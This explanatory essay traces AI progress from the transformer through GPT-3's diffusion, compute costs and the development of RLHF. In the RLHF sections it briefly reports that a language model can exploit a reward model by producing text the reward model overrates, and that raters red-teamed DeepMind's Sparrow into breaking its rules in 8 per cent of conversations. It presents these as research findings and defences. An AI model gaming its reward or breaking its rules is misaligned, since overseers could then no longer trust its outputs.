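In this record, no team had the transformer to itself after publication. OpenAI's GPT took a year to appear because it was a new application of the design, not because the design was hard to copy. Four months later, BERT gave outsiders an open-weight model that was better than GPT. These intervals are short even by the standard of the ImageNet contests.

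### Why Google did not keep the lead

Google's early success with BERT makes it harder to explain why OpenAI later pulled ahead in large text-generating models, beginning with GPT-3 in 2020. Those models used the transformer, which Google had invented.

Part of the explanation is simply that Google published the work. Once the paper and code were public, Google's advantage lay in its staff, data and chips rather than in the idea. The company was also slow to turn research into new products, and it had more to protect than a newcomer with no established product. Illia Polosukhin, one of the paper's eight authors, said in a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2023) that "Google doesn't move unless [an idea is] a billion-dollar business". According to the same column, Google already used advanced AI to process text in 2017, and many of its researchers saw little reason to replace methods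 that worked.

These recollections date from after ChatGPT's success, when everyone knew which choice had paid off. Google did not respond to the columnist's request for comment. The recollections also fit the years after 2018 better than 2018 itself, when Google responded to GPT very quickly. BERT was good at analysing text, but it was trained to fill in missing words, which made it less suited to writing, and writing turned out to be the more important use.

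All eight authors eventually left Google. Polosukhin left in 2017, and Łukasz Kaiser joined OpenAI in 2021. Others founded companies, including Cohere and Character.AI (PYMNTS, *End of an Era at Google DeepMind*). The last to leave, Llion Jones, was planning to start his own company (The Star, *AI researcher who helped write landmark paper is leaving Google*, 2023). OpenAI built GPT while several of them were still at Google, so the departures can't explain why Google lost exclusive use of the method. They did spread practical experience that readers could not get from the paper.

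Google later paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer and part of his team from Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). It paid far more for their experience than it had paid for Hinton's company. In June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI.

### The transformer's share of progress

A gain of two BLEU points is hard to compare with a fall in image-recognition errors, so researchers often convert an advance into a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If a new method reaches the same result with half the compute, the gain is 2.

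In an early estimate from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that a transformer matched a 2014 recurrent system at English–French translation with 61 times less compute. But the systems were three years apart, so the figure also includes other improvements made in between.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the transformer's contribution from everything else. They collected about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023, 103 of them transformers, with each model's parameter count, amount of training text and loss, a measure of how badly it predicts words. They then fitted a formula in which loss falls with more parameters, more text and better methods. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.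 If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 22,000.

Ho and colleagues estimated the gain from the transformer alone at a factor of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because successive gains multiply, the transformer's share of the total is log 7.2 / log 22,000, or about a fifth. It would then account for nearly two of the nine years of progress in methods, at the usual rate. This estimate is compatible with Hanson's view that most value comes from many smaller advances. Ho and colleagues also found that increases in compute had contributed more to performance than better methods had.

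Whether the transformer passes Hanson's test of a tenfold improvement depends on how the improvement is measured. The estimated gain in compute efficiency is 7.2-fold, a little short of the threshold, but the uncertainty interval extends well beyond ten. The same gain improved text prediction only slightly, lowering the part of the loss that models can remove by 4.6 per cent.

### Gains that grow with compute

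Ho and colleagues estimated nearly the same gain from the transformer at every compute budget, with 6.6 for a model trained with 10²² FLOP and 7.2 for one trained with 10²⁵. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small LSTMs and transformers of many sizes themselves and measured how quickly each kind improved with more compute.

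In experiments that changed one part of a small transformer at a time, such as its activation function or training schedule, most changes gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for every change since the LSTM gave a 21.7-fold gain, but making all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

The next experiment showed that a larger gain could come from scale. For both the transformer and the LSTM, the removable part of the loss falls roughly as a constant divided by C^b, where C is the compute. The exponent b was larger for the transformer, so its advantage widened as the models grew. Within the range of the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a factor of about 77 at the budgets of 2017.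 Extrapolating to a typical 2023 budget of about 10²² FLOP, they get 352, even for an early transformer without later refinements.

They call such a change scale-dependent. By switching from LSTMs to transformers, a developer at the smallest of these scales could match its old results with an eighth of the compute, while one at the 2023 scale could do so with less than a three-hundredth. If a published improvement saves every laboratory the same fraction of compute, a laboratory with ten times its rival's compute stays ten times ahead in effective compute, but if the fraction grows with the budget, its lead widens even though both can use the same paper.

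Gundlach and colleagues found one other important scale-dependent change. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to use most of any increase in compute for larger networks. In 2022 a team at DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that the amount of training text should grow just as fast as the network. This correction contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 compute budget. All the other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6, bringing the combined factor to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of this, and the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 per cent.

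If these figures are right, Hanson's first premise fails for the efficiency of language models, because two changes out of many produced most of the gain. The figures also count against his low estimate of architecture's importance, but they support his view that hardware drives progress in algorithms, since most of the transformer's benefit appeared only as developers bought more compute.

One large idea can also produce a smooth curve of progress. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, so the gain from the transformer kept rising long after 2017 without any further invention. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger transformers improves by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but its gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant. Steadily rising compute would also produce the pattern that Ho and colleagues had found, in which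 improvement in methods did not slow after 2018. They took this as a sign that the transformer was not a single pivotal step followed by lesser ones.

### Objections to the estimates

The figure of 352 depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a quarter as many as the smaller version of BERT, and small errors in the exponents become large errors at the amounts of compute used in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25 per cent in each direction, and the two main changes still accounted for most of the gain. This check does not rule out that the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and very little time on large LSTMs, so better methods for training LSTMs might narrow the gap.

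The total is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times the estimate of 3,360. Many small improvements that nobody has tested could explain the difference, as could better training data. But the 22,000 may be too high. Ho and colleagues extrapolated it because they had no pair of models that showed so large a saving, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a later analysis by Whitfill that would reduce it about tenfold.

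A more basic objection is that comparing an LSTM with a transformer treats several inventions as one step. The transformer combines attention, residual shortcuts and other inventions, some of which were several years old. Listing these separately would give a less lumpy history from the same data. Measuring compute savings also misses small changes that mainly keep training from breaking down. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to train larger transformers with an older optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, unless each training step processed very little text. This fits Hanson's point about supporting ideas, even if those ideas add little to the measured total.

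I am much more confident in the direction of the result than in the exact share of 88 per cent. Other researchers had already seen transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition, and the gain within the experiments rose from 7.9 to 29 without any extrapolation.

Scale-dependent ideas may also be harder for small teams to find, because they can look unimpressive, or even harmful, in a small-scale test. The transformer's advantage, however, was plain after twelve hours of training on eight processors. Many laboratories had enough compute to discover it, but few had enough to get the most out of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds that a laboratory with little compute can copy one with more, but the larger laboratory can also copy the smaller one. Even quick copying therefore does little to offset a large gap in compute.

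## GPT-3 and the bet on scale, 2020–2022

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It had almost the same transformer design as the company's previous language model, GPT-2, but was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI's researchers had measured how language models improve with size, and the company was willing to spend millions of dollars on a single training run to follow the trend further. Nobody completed a deliberate copy for almost two years, although rivals already had the design and several had more money than OpenAI.

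### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted text. They used the loss, which is the average of −ln p across all tokens (words or fragments of words), where p is the probability the model gave to each token when predicting it from the text before it. The loss is lower when the predictions are better, so a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

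When a model had enough text and training time, its loss depended on its number of parameters, N, through a power law:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is about 8.8 × 10¹³

Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, so each doubling lowers the loss by about 5 per cent, whatever the model's initial size.

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the size of GPT-2, N_c/N is about 58,700 and the formula gives a loss of 2.30. For one with 175 billion, the size of GPT-3, N_c/N is about 503 and the loss is 1.60, or 30 per cent lower. The typical probability of the correct token therefore rises from 10 per cent (e^−2.30) to 20 per cent (e^−1.60). The 1.60 figure is an illustration, not GPT-3's measured loss. The constants depend on the text and the vocabulary, N leaves out the parameters that encode vocabulary and word positions, and the formula assumes ample text.

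Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text and for compute. Ten times as much compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent, if the developer split it well between a larger model and more text. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with six very wide layers had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with 48 narrower layers.

Their results implied that developers with ten times as much compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. The results favored model size because a larger model needs fewer tokens to reach a given loss, even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the loss falls faster with more text than with more parameters. Most developers followed this advice until DeepMind corrected it with Chinchilla in 2022.

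The returns in this law are small but predictable, so a developer could estimate what a very expensive training run would achieve before paying for it. OpenAI still took a risk, because Kaplan and colleagues had tested no model larger than 1.5 billion parameters and expected the trend to flatten eventually. The law also covered only the average quality of a model's predictions, so nobody could use it to tell which new tasks a model with a lower loss would be able to do.

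### Learning from examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, a network with 96 layers and 175 billion parameters, ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model that used all its weights on every input. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), GPT-3's design differed from GPT-2's only in some of its attention patterns, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. A common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token puts its training compute at 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 14,000 times the compute used to train the large translation transformer of 2017.

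Until then, a developer who wanted a language model to do a new task usually had to fine-tune it on thousands of labelled examples. With GPT-3, a user could instead put a few examples in the prompt, the text that the model is asked to continue. If the prompt lists several English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, the model is likely to continue with the French for that word. The weights do not change, so the same model can translate for one user and correct grammar for the next. GPT-3's prompt and output could total 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 examples of a typical task.

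On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent correctly with no examples, 68.0 per cent with one and 71.2 per cent with several. The last score was the best yet for a system that answered without looking anything up, even counting systems fine-tuned for the task. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about passages, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples, up from GPT-2's 55, but the best fine-tuned systems scored above 90. GPT-3 still did badly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also found that some test questions had appeared in the web pages used for training, though they thought this had raised few scores by much.

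From the outside, GPT-3 looked like a very lumpy advance. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says GPT-2 mostly lacked the ability to learn from the prompt. Researchers at a workshop summarised in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came just from a larger model and more data.

OpenAI trained seven smaller models for comparison, with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues found that scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and rose faster when the prompt included several examples than when it included none. Much of the apparent jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3 came from OpenAI making one large increase in spending and skipping the sizes in between. Other developers had raised the record for model size in smaller steps, through 8 and 11 billion parameters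 to the 17 billion of a Microsoft model in early 2020.

Hanson's test was about better architectures, and GPT-3 had hardly any new architecture, so this is a different kind of lump. But a company that moves far along a smooth scaling curve with one large purchase of compute can be as far ahead, for a while, as one that has found a new idea.

### Three ways to count the delay

In late 2022, Ben Cottier finished *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a Rethink Priorities study of how other developers caught up with GPT-3. He examined nine models in detail, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 people who worked on language models or AI policy. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it used all its weights on every input, learned by predicting the next token, was trained with at least 10²³ FLOP (about a third of GPT-3's compute), and had enough training text to roughly follow the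 known scaling laws. Seven of the nine models qualified, and he included the other two because they were serious attempts that fell short.

In a wider survey up to September 2022, Cottier found 13 models that met the definition. The table lists some of the main rivals to GPT-3, along with PanGu-α, which did not qualify. None of their developers was trying to copy GPT-3 exactly.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Announced | Cottier's comparison with GPT-3 |
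|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and Chinese partners | 207 billion | 2021 | Worse |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | 204 billion | May 2021 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 245 billion | October 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 | Better |
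| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | 260 billion | December 2021 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Better |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to which of these models equalled GPT-3, as *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, in the newsletter Last Week in AI, cautioned at the time. PanGu-α had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained the full-size version on only about 40 billion tokens, using about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Comparisons across languages are also imprecise, because most of the English tests on which OpenAI reported its results can't be used on a Korean or Chinese model. Cottier therefore had to judge several of these models largely by their training compute. HyperCLOVA's compute was itself uncertain by a factor of ten, and he gave the model only a 50 per cent chance of being as powerful as GPT-3.

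The first model better than GPT-3 was Gopher, which DeepMind finished training in December 2020. Rethink Priorities puts the delay at seven months, counting from GPT-3's publication to the end of Gopher's training. This leaves out the time when OpenAI had GPT-3 in private. Cottier's best guess, with low confidence, is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019. If so, OpenAI had a model of this quality about 14 months before DeepMind did. Outsiders learned of Gopher only when DeepMind published its paper a year after training, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. Of these three intervals, the 14 months matter most for a local takeoff but have the weakest evidence.

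A deliberate copy took longer. In May 2022, 23 months after the GPT-3 paper, Meta published OPT-175B, a model of the same size built mainly to replicate GPT-3. Cottier counted a replication as successful if the new model had the same architecture and scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same benchmarks. OPT only just passed, with accuracy about 2 per cent lower on average across 14 benchmarks. Cottier admitted that the threshold was somewhat arbitrary and chosen partly because Meta had called the two models comparable in its paper. In January 2023 he added a note saying that OPT was very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall. If so, the first serious attempt at full size came after 23 months, and an equal copy took longer.

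Meta gave OPT's full weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people could get them. Two months after OPT's release, BigScience, an open collaboration led largely by Hugging Face, released BLOOM, whose weights anyone could download. Cottier's January 2023 note also applied to BLOOM. GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University announced in August 2022, was probably better than GPT-3, but in October users still had to apply for its weights. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was freely available to download.

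Within little more than a year of AlexNet, there was an equal result from a rival, a deliberate copy and an open-weight equivalent. After GPT-3, a rival's equal result (Gopher) took 7 to 19 months, depending on the dates used, and a deliberate copy (OPT) took at least 23. After 29 months, no open-weight model had clearly matched GPT-3. Whether the field appears to catch up quickly therefore depends on whether one cites Gopher or OPT.

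The 23-month delay is also a poor measure of how hard the work was, because most of it passed before Meta started on OPT. Meta then needed an estimated 78 days to produce the trained model, including 33 days of training, and another four months to publish.

### What a copy cost

The follower paid far less than the originator. The table gives estimates from Rethink Priorities, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

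| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final training run | $12 million (5–33 million) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million (15–130 million) | $6 million (4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Most of the sevenfold saving on the final run seems to have come from better chips, though Meta also knew that the approach worked and could read how OpenAI had done it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100 processors. Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent and could be up to six times as efficient for this purpose, an advantage that a developer with no knowledge of GPT-3 would also have had in 2022.

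Knowledge probably made more difference to team size and the number of failed attempts. By 2022 Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, a program for splitting the training of a huge model across many processors, and its engineers had published advice on using it with thousands of them. OpenAI had not released its own software for this, so others had to solve the problem again. Once they shared their solution, the next team's work was much easier. Meta, AI21 Labs and BigScience all used Nvidia's code.

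Better methods also reduced the compute needed to match GPT-3's loss. Cottier used the formula behind Chinchilla to calculate that a developer could reach the same expected loss with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. This would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of the compute used for GPT-3. The smaller model would also be cheaper to run and simpler to train. But the developer would have to collect about four times as much text, and an equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on particular tasks.

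### Compute, engineers and belief

Meta could easily afford the million dollars or more that the final training run cost, but most university groups could not. Rethink Priorities concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by a shortage of engineers who could train very large models. On average, compute for a GPT-3-like project cost about 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model had come from a company with its own machine-learning research and more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership with such a company.

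Money and skill could partly substitute for each other. Cottier estimated that replicating GPT-3 on a total compute budget of $2 million would have required the staff and machines of one of the top three to seven laboratories. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant full-time experience between them could have done it, because they could have afforded less efficient training and more mistakes. He based these figures on a simple model and was about 70 per cent confident in their broad implications.

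EleutherAI's attempt to replicate GPT-3 supports the view that compute was the bottleneck. The volunteer research collective began with free access to Google's processors, which was not enough. The cloud company CoreWeave then lent the group graphics processors in return for help testing its equipment. In February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model that was clearly weaker than GPT-3. The group had used less than a third of GPT-3's compute and spent essentially none of its own money.

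Sid Black, who did most of the work on GPT-NeoX, told Cottier that a lack of compute had held the group back more than a lack of talent. He thought the group could probably have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more processors, which were scarce at the time. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance that the team had the necessary skills at 40 to 50 per cent. Stella Biderman, another leading member, said the group had lacked the compute to test as much as it should have, and had probably been a bit lucky that the 20-billion-parameter run worked. Their accounts don't settle whether a volunteer team could have trained a model nearly nine times larger.

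BigScience avoided the same fate with a grant of about €3 million in computing time on a French public supercomputer. Sponsorship could therefore remove the obstacle, but a government or company first had to decide that the project was worthwhile.

None of this explains why Google and DeepMind were late, since they already had the chips, the data and the engineers. Rethink Priorities concluded that they hadn't realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be, or how predictable the gains from scale were. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority.

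Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, had reached a similar conclusion in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. He argued that OpenAI's richer rivals could afford such models but did not believe in them. He thought Google's researchers were too concerned with practical, short-term results, and that DeepMind expected to build intelligence from many specially designed parts. OpenAI had less money and bet it on the idea that simple networks would keep improving as they grew.

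Branwen's account fits Google better than DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that he and his new colleagues began scaling up language models soon after he arrived, before the GPT-3 paper, and that GPT-3 then gave the work "an organizational push". DeepMind had a better model seven months after the paper, while Google had one, PaLM, after an estimated 18 months. Cottier thinks this is because OpenAI was the most focused on scale, DeepMind somewhat less and Google least. This is plausible, but it depends on a few people's recollections and the order in which the models appeared, and Cottier knew almost nothing about DeepMind's or Google's plans.

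Cottier also estimated how far GPT-3 was ahead of expectations. If the average training compute of earlier models had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached GPT-3's level in June 2022, about 25 months after the GPT-3 paper. Adjusting for the largest models always being above average cut the gap to two months. A researcher at another laboratory thought GPT-3 had led competitors to scale up about a year early. Cottier's weighted average was 11 months, with an interval of 5 to 17. The three estimates differ too much for the average to be very informative by itself, but all of them put OpenAI's spending ahead of the trend, by between two months and about two years.

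### The effect of publishing

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings but withheld the weights, the training code and the prepared data. From June 2020, it let selected users send prompts to the model through an online service. Rethink Priorities estimated that access to all the training settings saves a lab about 8 per cent of the compute needed to replicate the model. The lack of published code may have delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks. These savings and delays are small next to the cost of compute, so withholding the weights did much more than withholding the code to keep GPT-3 exclusive.

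OpenAI could have withheld the lesson that scale pays off only by keeping the whole result secret. Cottier estimated that without the papers on scaling laws and GPT-3, another developer would have taken about six months to discover the laws or develop an equally capable model, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 18 months. If those six months ran from May 2020, that developer would have succeeded slightly sooner than DeepMind finished Gopher, even though DeepMind had the GPT-3 paper to spur it on. The estimate makes more sense as a delay added to the time rivals actually took, especially since Cottier based it on his estimate of how much GPT-3 had sped up DeepMind and Google. In that case, a secretive OpenAI might have kept its lead until about the middle of 2021.

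His evidence for any delay at all is reasonable. Nobody announced another GPT-3-like model for a year, and then many developers announced them in quick succession, as one would expect if most had started after seeing the paper. He therefore doubted that independent discovery played much part. The main evidence for independent discovery is DeepMind's early start.

Hanson's second condition for a local takeoff is that one team must be able to hide its discovery for long enough. The discovery behind GPT-3 was unusually easy to state, and a rival that learned of it could act on it with known methods. If complete secrecy would have gained OpenAI only about six months, or even 18, the condition fails here unless the company could have used the extra time to make much larger advances. GPT-3 could not speed up AI research nearly enough for that.

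Both leading developers delayed publishing their results. Cottier estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind the Gopher paper for nine, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. A senior member of OpenAI recalled the wait as stressful because another lab might have published first. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly, but he could not say by how much.

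The GPT-3 paper attracted little public attention at first. OpenAI had written it to avoid hype and published it without its usual blog announcement. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed low for about six weeks, then rose steeply in mid-July 2020, when people with access to the online service began posting examples of the model writing working code. Cottier ranked this publicity as the factor that most sped up the development of rival models, ahead of sponsored compute and free software. OpenAI had protected the weights by offering the model as a service, but competitors could still see from the service what a model of that size could do.

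## Human feedback and ChatGPT, 2017–2023

OpenAI had trained GPT-3 to continue text, so when given a question, the model might answer it or might write more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reduces this problem by training a model to produce answers that people prefer. ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, made the method famous. Before its release, three laboratories had published assistants trained this way, and Google had built a chat system by other means.

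### The three steps of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a family of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions on its website.

The first step is imitation. OpenAI collected answers that the contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce similar ones. A weakness of imitation is that it penalizes all departures from the human's text in much the same way. The model may be penalized no more for inventing a fact than for choosing a different synonym.

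The second step teaches a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people like. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so this produces comparisons quickly. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and gives a single number, r. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

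where log is the natural logarithm and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. The reward model in effect predicts how likely a person is to prefer the first answer to the second, and the loss is high when it gave a low probability to the choice the person actually made.

Suppose a contractor prefers a clear explanation of why the sky is blue to an answer that only repeats the question. An untrained reward model might score the explanation 0.5 and the repetition 1.5. The difference is −1, so the predicted probability that the contractor prefers the explanation is σ(−1), or 0.27, and the loss is 1.31. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. If they reach 1.4 and 0.4, the difference is 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The size of the gradient for each score also falls, from 0.73 to 0.27, because it equals one minus the predicted probability.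 Pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

In the third step, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so a fairly small number of human judgements can guide a great deal of training.

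But the reward model is only an approximation of human taste, and a language model under pressure to raise its score may find strange text that the reward model overrates. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model produced by the first step:

reward = r − β log(p_new/p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the current model gives the answer, p_start is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.2, a gushing answer that scores 2.0 but has become 1,000 times as likely as under the starting model has a penalty of 0.2 × ln 1,000, or 1.38, which leaves 0.62. A plain answer that scores 1.2 and has become only twice as likely has a penalty of 0.14, which leaves it with a higher final score of 1.06.

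### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

The method is older than GPT-3. In June 2017, the month of the transformer paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) used it to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. A person compared pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned from these choices while the program learned to earn high scores from the reward model. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which would be hard to specify in code.

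"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) is hard to credit to a single originator. The team came from OpenAI and DeepMind, and they wrote that they followed the same basic approach as papers by Akrour and others from 2012 and 2014. Their formula for turning scores into preferences goes back to a 1952 statistical model. They saw their contribution as making the approach work with deep networks and on much harder tasks.

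Applying human feedback to language took several more years. In OpenAI's first attempt at summaries (2019), the model learned to copy sentences from the original because the contractors preferred such summaries, though the researchers did not. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and checked their judgements throughout. Contractors then agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

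The new model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, summarised posts from the website Reddit. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Part of the gain came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues published their 64,832 comparisons, so other laboratories could train reward models without hiring people to compare summaries.

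InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any request a customer might type. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included helpful examples. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made up information in 21 per cent of answers, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

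The gain in how well people liked the answers was worth more than a hundredfold increase in size, which looks far larger than the tenfold improvement in Hanson's test. But on several public benchmarks of language ability, RLHF made the model slightly worse until OpenAI mixed some of GPT-3's original training text back in. Good examples in the prompt could also close part of the gap, which suggests that much of the ability was already in GPT-3 and that the new training mainly made it easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, though the results hardly changed when they used prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

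The history is also less lumpy than the single comparison suggests. Each stage reused the previous one's formula and added practical improvements, such as better instructions for the contractors. InstructGPT's reward model memorised the pairs when they were all shuffled together, and the researchers solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt at the same time.

### The assistants built before ChatGPT

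Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees, described its own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (April 2022), a month after the InstructGPT paper. Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. Some workers asked for help with ordinary tasks, while others tried to provoke harmful replies so that the model could be trained to avoid them. Anthropic retrained the models about once a week on new conversations.

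Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic skipped the stage of imitating written demonstrations, used much larger reward models and trained explicitly against harmful answers. Its larger assistants did better than models without the feedback training on nearly all the benchmarks, so Anthropic did not see the drops in performance that OpenAI had reported. Crowdworkers preferred the best assistant's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57 per cent of the time, though Bai and colleagues advised caution about this result.

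One month is too short for Anthropic to have read OpenAI's paper and built all this in response. But the teams had a common history, so this wasn't independent discovery either. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown had co-written the 2017 paper and were now at Anthropic. Amanda Askell is an author of both assistant papers, having moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in between. Jan Leike had gone from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he helped lead the InstructGPT project. Published papers would probably have been enough to spread RLHF, but several of its developers also took their experience to new labs.

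DeepMind's version, Sparrow, followed in September 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) started from the language model Chinchilla and gave it 23 rules, such as not making threats and not claiming to have feelings. Raters chose the best replies, as in other RLHF projects, but they also tried to talk Sparrow into breaking the rules, one at a time, and succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. Sparrow could search the web and show its evidence, which supported its answers to factual questions 78 per cent of the time.

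Google's own system, LaMDA, came before all three. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers judge whether single replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe. They fine-tuned the model on these ratings, without any reinforcement learning, so that it could also rate its own replies. LaMDA wrote several possible replies, discarded those it rated unsafe and returned the highest-rated of the rest.

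| System | Developer | Paper | Parameters of largest model | Use of human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion | Fine-tuning on ratings, then filtering and ranking of replies |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | March 2022 | 175 billion | RLHF on ranked answers |
| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic | April 2022 | 52 billion | RLHF on pairs of replies |
| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | 70 billion | RLHF on preferred replies and broken rules |

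The four teams used different tests and raters, so their results can't be used to rank the assistants, but they do show that laboratories other than OpenAI could make the technique work. One rival published a comparable system a month after InstructGPT, and another did so after six months. Cost was less of an obstacle than with GPT-3, at least for a laboratory that already had a large language model, because the extra work required only a few dozen contractors and tens of thousands of prompts.

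### Why OpenAI was first with the public

OpenAI's (2022) launch announcement presented ChatGPT as a sibling of InstructGPT, free to use during a "research preview" that would collect feedback on its strengths and weaknesses. The training method was the same, and the main change was in the data. OpenAI had its trainers write whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and added these to the InstructGPT examples. Anyone with a web browser could now talk to such a model, whereas InstructGPT had mainly reached developers and people experimenting with OpenAI's service.

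The release also fitted OpenAI's practice of releasing systems in stages and learning from how people used them. OpenAI called this "iterative deployment" and described ChatGPT as the latest step in it, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly*. The company had let outsiders use GPT-3 since 2020. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called ChatGPT an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

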